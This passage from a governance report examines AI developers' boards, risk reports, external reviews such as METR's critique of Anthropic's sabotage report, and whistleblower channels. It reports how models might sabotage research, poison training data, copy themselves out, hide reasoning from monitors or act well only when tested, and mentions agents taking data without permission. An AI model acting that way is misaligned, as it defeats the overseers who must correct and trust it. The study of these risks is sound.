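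The trustees are experienced, but Christiano, the founding trustee who knew most about the technical side of AI safety, has left. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees have a broad right to request information and help from Anthropic. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid an expense far greater than any benefit. It must give the trustees advance notice of certain major decisions, and it sends them the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. A right to request information is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem, so the trustees depend on those reports to learn about dangers that nobody has mentioned to them.

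### Who can change the trust

The main objection to the trust is that a large enough majority of stockholders can alter it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, because the trust is an experiment that might go wrong. The majority required rises as the trust gains power. Under the original terms, the trustees and directors could also agree on changes between themselves, but only until the trust could elect most of the board.

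Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public changes who could use the failsafe. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company owned by the seven co-founders will receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees will get another class of stock, with votes on a few subjects. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust.

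Outside investors would therefore struggle to weaken the trust against the founders' wishes, which helps if the main threat to safety is a stockholder who wants faster growth. But the founders also run the company, and they can overrule the trust with their employees' help, so it is a weaker check on the founders' own mistakes.

Managers also have a large role in the board's affairs. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei chairs the board and that an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules allows her to sit on the committee that nominates directors. The trustees cannot themselves dismiss her brother, CEO Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust acts only through the directors it elects, so it would have to persuade or replace those directors first.

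### Better directors with the same papers

Even if nobody ever interferes with the trust, choosing good directors is a different task from finding dangers. Suppose again that staff notice 80% of the signs of a danger and each later step loses half, so that one sign in ten leads to action. A trust then brings in excellent directors, who understand 80% of what managers pass on and act on 80% of that:

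0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

That is more than twice as good, which is a strong reason to care about who sits on a board. But managers still hold back half of the signs, however good the directors are.

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed to go public. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines. He is presumably used to regulators who require evidence before a drug goes on sale and reports of side effects afterwards, and that experience could be useful at an AI company. Neither man has built AI models, so the committee needs someone else to assess the evidence in risk reports.

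### The pilot report on sabotage

A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic wrote its first as a rehearsal in the summer of 2025, before its policy required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company wanted to find gaps in its safety plans and try out internal and external review.

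The subject was sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might hide a flaw in a program or spoil the data used to train its successor. Anthropic left out harm that people deliberately cause with a model and milder faults such as sycophancy. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the work began.

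Anthropic (2025) claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The company then examined nine routes to catastrophe, including a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model corrupting decisions inside a major government. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the nine routes well enough. The hardest route to rule out was a model leaking Anthropic's secrets to damage the company, which was also the route that led least directly to catastrophe.

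Some of the evidence came from tests of whether Opus 4 could misbehave unnoticed. In one, the model had to do a harmless main job and a harmful side job without a monitor catching it. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side job. In another, a model had to commit sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the most realistic conditions, but was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work looked obviously different. Anthropic admitted that better prompts might have brought out more skill.

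### What the reviewers disputed

Two groups checked the argument. One was Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which could read everything the company removed from the public version. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who wrote the team's review, agreed with the overall assessment of risk, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports.

The other group was METR, the nonprofit that later investigated OpenAI's agents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reached the same overall conclusion. METR had seen a draft of the internal review while working on its own, so the two conclusions are not completely independent. The table shows how far METR accepted each part of the case.

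| What Anthropic claimed | METR's verdict | METR's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks | Agreed | A very expensive set-up, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make it reliable on hour-long software tasks |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agreed | Hiding a bad goal may be simple, and need no written reasoning |
| It probably has no stable dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | It might recognise a test without mentioning this, and behave well for that reason |
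| None of the nine routes adds much risk | Agreed | Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data |

METR considered the doubts in the last three rows significant, but none was serious enough to change its conclusion. The doubts about hidden reasoning matter most because they affect several kinds of evidence. METR thought that training might teach a model to leave its real motives out of its written reasoning, much as a person can learn to avoid a subject without deciding to each time. Monitors that read the reasoning would then find nothing, and so would testers who looked there for signs that the model knew it was being tested. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

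Anthropic had also cited trials in which auditors found a fault that researchers had planted in a model. METR found this unconvincing because the planted behaviour was common, surprising and easy to trigger. It wanted to know whether the auditors would catch rare or sophisticated behaviour.

Anthropic let METR question the list of nine routes as well as check the analysis, and METR judged the list sufficient. But METR thought Anthropic had paid too little attention to the chance that a model could steer safety researchers towards the wrong projects without spoiling any particular experiment. This was the closest METR came to finding a danger that Anthropic had not listed, and it still concerned sabotage, the subject Anthropic had set.

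### A wrong answer about training

METR's most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to make about the model and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training punishes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it. Its reasoning would then be a poor guide to its intentions.

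Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic has since moved away from this kind of training, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Bowman and colleagues credit the exercise with supporting such changes.

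Researchers already knew about the danger, so METR had not discovered a new one. But Anthropic had been wrong about a fact in its own training process, which weakened one of its three main claims. A board reading the first draft could not have known this. The question that exposed the mistake was similar to Helen Toner's request for the safety approvals at OpenAI, but thinking of it required knowledge of training. Anthropic deserves credit for checking its first answer instead of repeating it, and for letting METR publish what happened.

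METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to test whether theirs would match. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had managed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

One interview provides little evidence. If one in ten relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong and would admit it, a single random interview would uncover the mistake 10% of the time, and ten interviews would uncover it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Volunteers are also not a random sample, and it is hard to guess whether worried employees would be more or less likely than others to come forward.

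METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. It asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage, which is reassuring only if staff know about the reporting channel and trust it.

Anthropic could check METR's review for confidential information before publication, but made no changes. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, a few of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is what a review should achieve, but a director who reads only the final version will think the company's first draft was better than it was. The safety committee should therefore ask for the earlier version as well.

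METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing alarming would be more credible. This advice seems even better since July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

The pilot report was already somewhat out of date when Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025. It covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, both of which had shown signs of detecting when they were being tested. This was acceptable for a pilot, but a board relying on such a report to approve a release would need it much sooner.

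### Reviews under the current policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now regularly produces risk reports. According to its transparency hub, updated in July 2026, each report covers the ways a model could cause harm, the safeguards, the overall level of risk and the company's decision on whether to continue development and release. Anthropic shares the reports with its board and the trust, and outside parties can review them.

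Staff can report a possible breach of the policy through an anonymous channel. A danger the policy does not mention more likely belongs in a separate forum for general concerns and suggestions. Anthropic promises to protect confidentiality in its reporting channels, but describes only the one for breaches as anonymous.

The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. A separate framework, written for California's law and other regulations, adds hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. So Anthropic's list is wider than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but it still covers only the risks it names.

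Outside review has become more frequent. METR (2026) published its assessment of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It published two versions because Anthropic had sent it a revised report while the public still had only the February one. METR says it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Customers were already using the model by then, so the review came too late to inform the decision to release it, though it could still lead to better safeguards or a withdrawal.

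That spring, METR also reviewed the section on AI doing AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work almost instantly. People still have to do the other 20 days' worth, so a test of whether AI has fully automated research would give the answer no. But the project now takes a fifth of the time:

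100 ÷ 20 = 5

If every project were like this, the company would do five years of research in one. Its safety staff would have a fifth of the usual time to understand each advance, and the board would get no warning from a threshold for full automation.

This is the best example from Anthropic of an outsider finding a gap in management's risk model, because METR challenged the choice of what to measure. METR also doubted some of the measurements, since its own earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like one Anthropic had used. But the review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had by then built a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, for which the same question was more urgent.

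### Internal audit

METR reviews Anthropic's evidence a few times a year, by invitation. The internal auditors that Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 would work at the company all year and report to the board. They would also coordinate with outside reviewers, so that neither group wrongly assumes the other has checked something.

Schuett's argument starts from the fact that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably, without anyone noticing. Internal auditors would not usually discover such an ability themselves, but they could discover that nobody was looking for one. If a company's policy promises a regular search for new dangers, for example, an auditor could ask for the last three dangers the search added to its list, who suggested them and which suggestions managers rejected. If the list had not changed in two years, she could tell the board so without knowing what was missing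 from it.

Anthropic's Stress-Testing team already does some of this work, and probably knows far more about models than most auditors would. Its review of the pilot concerned one argument about one model. Internal auditors would also check routine matters, such as whether staff logged every incident, whether anyone had followed up METR's recommendations, and whether the answers on a checklist matched the training records. An auditor making that last check might have caught the mistake about the chain of thought before METR did.

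Schuett's worry that senior managers could capture the auditors is realistic. Managers control access to people and documents, and an auditor who hopes for a better job at the company has a reason not to annoy them. The directors can reduce this danger by hiring the head of internal audit, setting her pay and meeting her without executives present, but she may still want managers to like her.

Finding auditors with enough skill would be difficult too. An accountant could confirm that the right manager had signed a test result without knowing whether the test was valid. To catch Anthropic's mistake, an auditor would have needed to know why it matters whether training rewards a model for the contents of its reasoning. Few people understand this, and AI developers pay them very well to do other work.

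Audits also take time, including that of the engineers who have to answer the questions. Boeing's internal audits found problems on the factory floor that the company did not fix, which is another reason to keep expectations modest.

### Embedded evaluators, state audits and the White House accord

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's review of the pilot took 69 days, from the first draft in August to publication in October, and relied mostly on documents and on Anthropic's answers. Evaluators already inside the company could see problems as they arise, and could ask for the record when an agent does something odd.

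OpenAI has begun to carry out its promise with the four assessors it announced in November. One of them, Transluce, is assigned to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which explicitly allows it to go beyond OpenAI's own list, at least in that area. Anthropic was further behind in late October, when thezvi still described its use of evaluators as a future plan.

Evaluators who stay for months may get used to what they see, and may hesitate to embarrass people they work with every day. They are also there only with the company's permission. The most valuable condition either company could offer them is the right to send the board's safety committee a letter at any time, on any subject, without showing it to a manager first. Otherwise the executives whose risk model is in question will decide which findings reach the directors.

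An Illinois measure, SB 315, will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. Mandatory audits have a large advantage over reviews by invitation, because a company can't end them when it dislikes the results. Whether they uncover dangers a developer hasn't listed will depend on what the auditors have to examine. If auditors only have to confirm that a developer follows its own published framework, they could give a perfect score to a company whose framework omits an important danger. The audits would do more good if auditors also had to judge how the company searches for new dangers, and if its directors received the full findings directly.

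An annual audit is also slow for this industry. A developer could train a model in February, release it in May and replace it in November before the auditor returns in January. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking a company's practices, such as how it handles warnings from staff, than to checking any one model.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes some of the same measures but is not legally enforceable. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. AP reported that Trump presented it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police".

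OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees on their boards, so that part of the accord requires little of them. The auditor could make more difference, provided she reports to the committee and can choose some of her own questions. If executives hire her to confirm that their controls are in place, she would mostly add another sign-off to the papers directors already receive.

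## Whistleblower channels at AI developers

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to work there, but an employee worried about a danger can write to its directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, did so before the company dismissed him in April 2024.

In a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo about protecting OpenAI's research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from spies, especially Chinese ones. He shared it with the board after a major security incident. "I got an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board," he said, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI #8*. He added that HR had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. By his account, OpenAI later questioned him about his team's loyalty and about what he had done during the board's attempt to remove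 Altman.

Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information at the time that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies.

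Press accounts of the podcast differ on why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI told him it was for his report to the directors, while NDTV emphasises the leak. He may well have heard both reasons. The HR warning matters more for other employees because, if he is right, OpenAI punished him just for telling the directors about a danger, which gave any colleague who heard about it a good reason to keep quiet.

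### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

People who leave a company can usually speak more freely than those who stay, but OpenAI's exit papers discouraged them from doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing nearly $2 million of stock he had already earned. That was 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In May 2024 it dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

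Until then, a director who wanted to know why safety researchers were leaving would have struggled to find one who could answer candidly. More than 500 people were under these agreements, according to a forum post that AIWI cites.

In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never barred such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. American companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). This rule covers a report about a dangerous model only if the report also concerns a securities violation.

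Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, had made a similar point in June 2024 in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what the signatories feared was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using contracts or earned stock to prevent criticism about risks, and to allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets. They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If these channels failed, they wanted companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public.

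The anonymous process would do the most to help directors detect dangers, because warnings would reach the board without a manager first deciding whether they were important enough.

### How a report travels at OpenAI

OpenAI replaced its original three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. The contractor in this report's opening example reads chat transcripts and notices a model talking lonely users into handing over their savings.

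OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, and its examples include "emerging risk from new model capabilities". An employee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule or that a model crossed a threshold for her worry to qualify. The policy's wording is much more welcoming than that of the *Preparedness Framework*.

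The policy covers contractors as well as employees, but OpenAI asks contractors to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A cautious contractor might assume that this also applies to safety concerns, and her staffing agency would have little reason to upset its client by passing them on.

OpenAI would like employees who notice a risk to discuss it with colleagues first, because judging it may take a lot of context. If that fails, or they feel uncomfortable doing it, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. The line lets them report the risk and answer follow-up questions anonymously. OpenAI handles these reports quite differently from reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment.

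| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated deadline |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
| What they do | Gather documents, interview people and decide whether anyone broke a rule | Ask whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
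| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | Word that the review has ended |
| Directors who may hear | The Audit Committee, if the allegation is serious enough | The Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" |

Compliance therefore decides, with the experts, whether the contractor's warning goes to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors. OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, which OpenAI investigates more fully, so the way an employee describes a problem could determine how thoroughly the company looks into it.

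Asking who decided that a risk was acceptable is useful for dangers that aren't on a list. If Compliance asks this about the model's effect on lonely users, it will discover that nobody decided, and it will have to find someone who can.

A whistleblower channel run by compliance works badly when managers have already heard a warning and rejected it, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when two employees complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Compliance could conclude that the right people had already made a business decision, and close the case without telling the directors. If the safety committee received a quarterly list of closed concerns, with a sentence on each, it could choose which to reopen.

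AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. It praised the new deadlines, although they appear only in the misconduct procedure. AIWI also found no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. It couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives.

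### What other developers have published

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about that officer goes to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board but is not an independent director. An employee worried about senior management would probably prefer to write to Narasimhan or Liddell, who sit on the safety and risk committee.

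Anthropic promised to monitor how well its policy works, which AIWI considers a first among frontier developers. For other safety problems, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggestions.

| Developer | What it had published by January 2026 | Who receives a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | Compliance |
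| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Not public |
| Meta | Fragments, but no full policy | Not public |
| xAI | Fragments, but no full policy | Not public |

Google told the Future of Life Institute, for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that it also has several internal policies on whistleblowing. Job applicants and outside researchers can't check how good those policies are. Neither Alphabet nor Meta answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. Meta has used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign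 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

### California's route to the board

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and comes closer than any other law discussed here to meeting the "Right to Warn" demand for a route to directors. Under the text published by FindLaw, a large frontier developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

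A manager who thinks a report is unimportant therefore can't legally keep it from the board. In the earlier example, where a manager passed on only half of the warning signs, the manager could no longer hold back any warning that someone filed through the channel.

Quarterly reports may still come too late. When a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board around 26 May 2026, 46 days remained before the agents took data from Hugging Face. If directors receive reports every 91 days, a warning filed on a random day reaches them within 46 days only about half the time:

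46 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.51

The company could easily do better by sending the most serious reports to the safety committee's chair straight away.

AIWI noted that OpenAI's January policy did not promise monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. The legal duties apply anyway, but employees who don't know that directors will see their reports may not file them. OpenAI does let everyone use its anonymous line, which goes further than the law requires.

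SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could mean most people who work on safety and security, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. California's older whistleblower law protects other employees if they report a breach of any law, including SB 53. Contractors generally have neither protection. An earlier draft of SB 53 included them, but they were later removed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The contractor with the transcripts can use OpenAI's channel, but she would therefore have trouble suing under SB 53 if the company ended her contract for doing so.

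The law makes retaliation easier to prove for the people it covers. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody can prove whether this was retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof would help with this problem, but probably not in her case, because a child-safety concern does not usually meet the law's definition of a catastrophic danger.

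LawAI notes that California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. The law's definition of a large developer depends on revenue and on how much computing power a company has used for training. In January, LawAI could publicly identify only OpenAI as meeting that definition, though Anthropic also publishes a framework written for the law.

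### Does the law cover an early worry?

Under SB 53, an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if she turns out to be wrong. But the law defines that risk narrowly, according to the copy held by AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. A model must also cause it by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

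The table applies these rules to worries from earlier cases, as if the law had been in force each time.

| Worry | Covered as a catastrophic danger? | Covered as a breach of the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents are reaching the internet without permission | Possibly, if the employee had reason to fear harm on that scale | Only if the company had broken its framework or another legal duty |
| A new ChatGPT model feels slightly off | No | Very unlikely |
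| A user who describes gun violence may attack someone | No, because a person would carry out the attack | Only if another law required a report |
| A model persuades lonely users to hand over their savings | Very unlikely, because the losses come from many separate conversations | Possibly, under consumer law |
| Staff skipped a test that the safety framework requires | The employee doesn't need to show this | Yes, for any employee |

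The law most clearly protects an employee who reports that the company skipped a test on management's own list. It gives the least protection to testers who have only a vague sense that something is wrong with a model, like those who tried the GPT-4o update. LawAI worries that the law's harm threshold will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate early on how much harm a new kind of danger might cause.

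An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation under SB 53. An employee who sent an honest but poorly supported report might therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified them. LawAI thinks companies could often identify the sender, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try.

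Lawmakers have a reason to set some threshold for legal protection. If any expression of doubt qualified, a company would find it hard to dismiss anyone who had ever criticised a launch. A better compromise might be to protect employees who take early worries to the company's own channel or a regulator, but to require stronger grounds for protecting those who go public.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law, and OpenAI's European appendix extends this to contractors, job applicants, suppliers and former employees. The directive protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if earlier reports produced no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. California's law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. According to Transformer,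 the EU's AI Act also protects whistleblowers, and in November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI. But the European rules mostly cover breaches of law, so they may not help someone worried about a danger that no law mentions.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no other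 law.

This would help the contractor considerably, though she would still need to describe a specific danger. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that terms such as "public health" might not clearly cover emerging risks like AI persuasion.

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal ones, and its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress replaced California's SB 53 without keeping its quarterly reporting requirement, directors would lose their only guaranteed source of information about what staff have reported.

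### Inside first

Companies have sensible reasons to want to hear about a danger first. A leaked document may show outsiders trade secrets or how to get around a safeguard. Managers can fix a problem faster if they hear about it directly, and they may know something that makes it less alarming. Debevoise advises companies to explain such context to whistleblowers, who may not know what other options would cost. It also tells companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless report can contain one sound concern.

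A company also cannot let each employee decide alone which secrets to share. A company that keeps dangerous research needs rules on sensitive information, like those OpenAI accused its three dismissed safety researchers of breaking.

The usual reply is that most whistleblowers do go inside first. James Ball, who has worked extensively with them as a journalist, writes in Transformer that nearly all had tried an official channel before approaching the press. AIWI found the same in its case studies of six named people:

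- Kokotajlo at OpenAI
- Frances Haugen at Facebook
- Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google
- Lukasz Krupski at Tesla
- Shane Jones at Microsoft

All six tried internal channels before taking their concerns outside, and AIWI reports some change at the company in every case. Some suffered serious consequences for speaking up. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still out of work when AIWI published his story.

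AIWI also collected 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. For example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions rather than the ones it released. A director who read only the final test results might not have noticed either.

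Not all of these cases involved a danger that management had missed. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved an internal document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. A channel that sent reports back to those people would have been nearly useless, but one that sent them to an independent director might have worked.

AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, used public sources and did not ask the companies for their accounts. The anonymous disclosures are the ones journalists chose to publish, and OpenAI's total of six may partly reflect how many reporters cover the company. The finding about company-level change is also weaker than it looks, because a complaint that changed nothing is less likely to become well known.

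The selection also makes internal channels look worse than they are. Suppose 100 employees report a danger inside their companies, managers deal properly with 90 of the reports, and five of the other ten employees go to the press. Every public case then follows a failed internal report, even though the channels worked nine times out of ten. The cases are good evidence that these six people did not rush to the press, but a board can't use them to estimate how often its own channel fails.

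Figures from American securities cases raise a different concern. AIWI reports that 75% of people who won SEC whistleblower awards had first reported internally, but that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group, reporting internally would carry about six times the risk of retaliation:

(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The figures cover different groups, so the true ratio could be much smaller. Some difference is almost inevitable, because a company can't punish someone for a secret report to a regulator. Employees still have reason to be careful, and AIWI advises them to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern even inside the company, which is sound advice for the employee but delays the warning.

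Anonymity may protect whistleblowers less than they hope. According to one of the anonymous disclosures, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with staff messages and documents to find out who had seen the information. A company may reasonably want to catch leakers, but an employee who knows about such a tool may doubt that any channel is anonymous.

To find out how common these doubts are, AIWI is surveying staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI about what they know of reporting channels and what stops them from speaking up. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026. People with a grievance are probably more likely to answer, and since respondents don't have to name their employer, the results may reveal little about any one company.

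In *AI Companies*, AIWI quotes insiders from its earlier survey. One felt uncomfortable even asking how to report a concern. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using an official channel. *AI Companies* does not give the number of respondents, so the remarks illustrate a problem but don't show how common it is.

Directors could check whether a whistleblower channel works by having someone outside management ask every employee and contractor three anonymous questions a year. These would cover whether they know how to reach the board, whether they would dare to, and whether they have seen a danger that they did not report. If 50 people answer yes to the last question and the channel received two reports that year, the directors know that they are missing something, though not what it is.

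## What has been measured: fraud hotlines, bank risk officers and AI safety ratings

Directors can survey staff to learn whether they would use a whistleblower channel, but a survey can't show whether the channel prevents harm. Researchers have come closest to measuring this for fraud, because a company can eventually add up its losses. They have also studied whether risk officers made banks safer and whether independent directors improved companies' results. There is far less data on AI developers, and most of it consists of ratings of their policies.

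### Tips and hotlines

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about the largest case each has recently investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

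Organisations with a hotline lost a median of $100,000 to fraud, compared with $150,000 at those without one, and the fraud typically lasted 12 months instead of 17. Hotlines may have contributed to this, but all 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with lower losses. Losses were 36% lower at organisations with employee support programmes, such as counselling, and 33% lower at those with hotlines. Counselling seems unlikely to prevent more theft than a hotline does, so much of the difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that has both. Size also matters, because 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with only 24% of smaller ones, and the smallest organisations had the highest median loss.

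People who discovered a fraud alerted management in 64% of cases and the board in only a quarter. Many of these frauds were too small to need a director's attention. Still, a company's hotline can receive many reports while its board hears about very few of them.

In the largest study of hotlines, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from a firm that sells reporting systems. All of these companies already had a system, so the study compares heavy use with light use rather than companies with and without a hotline.

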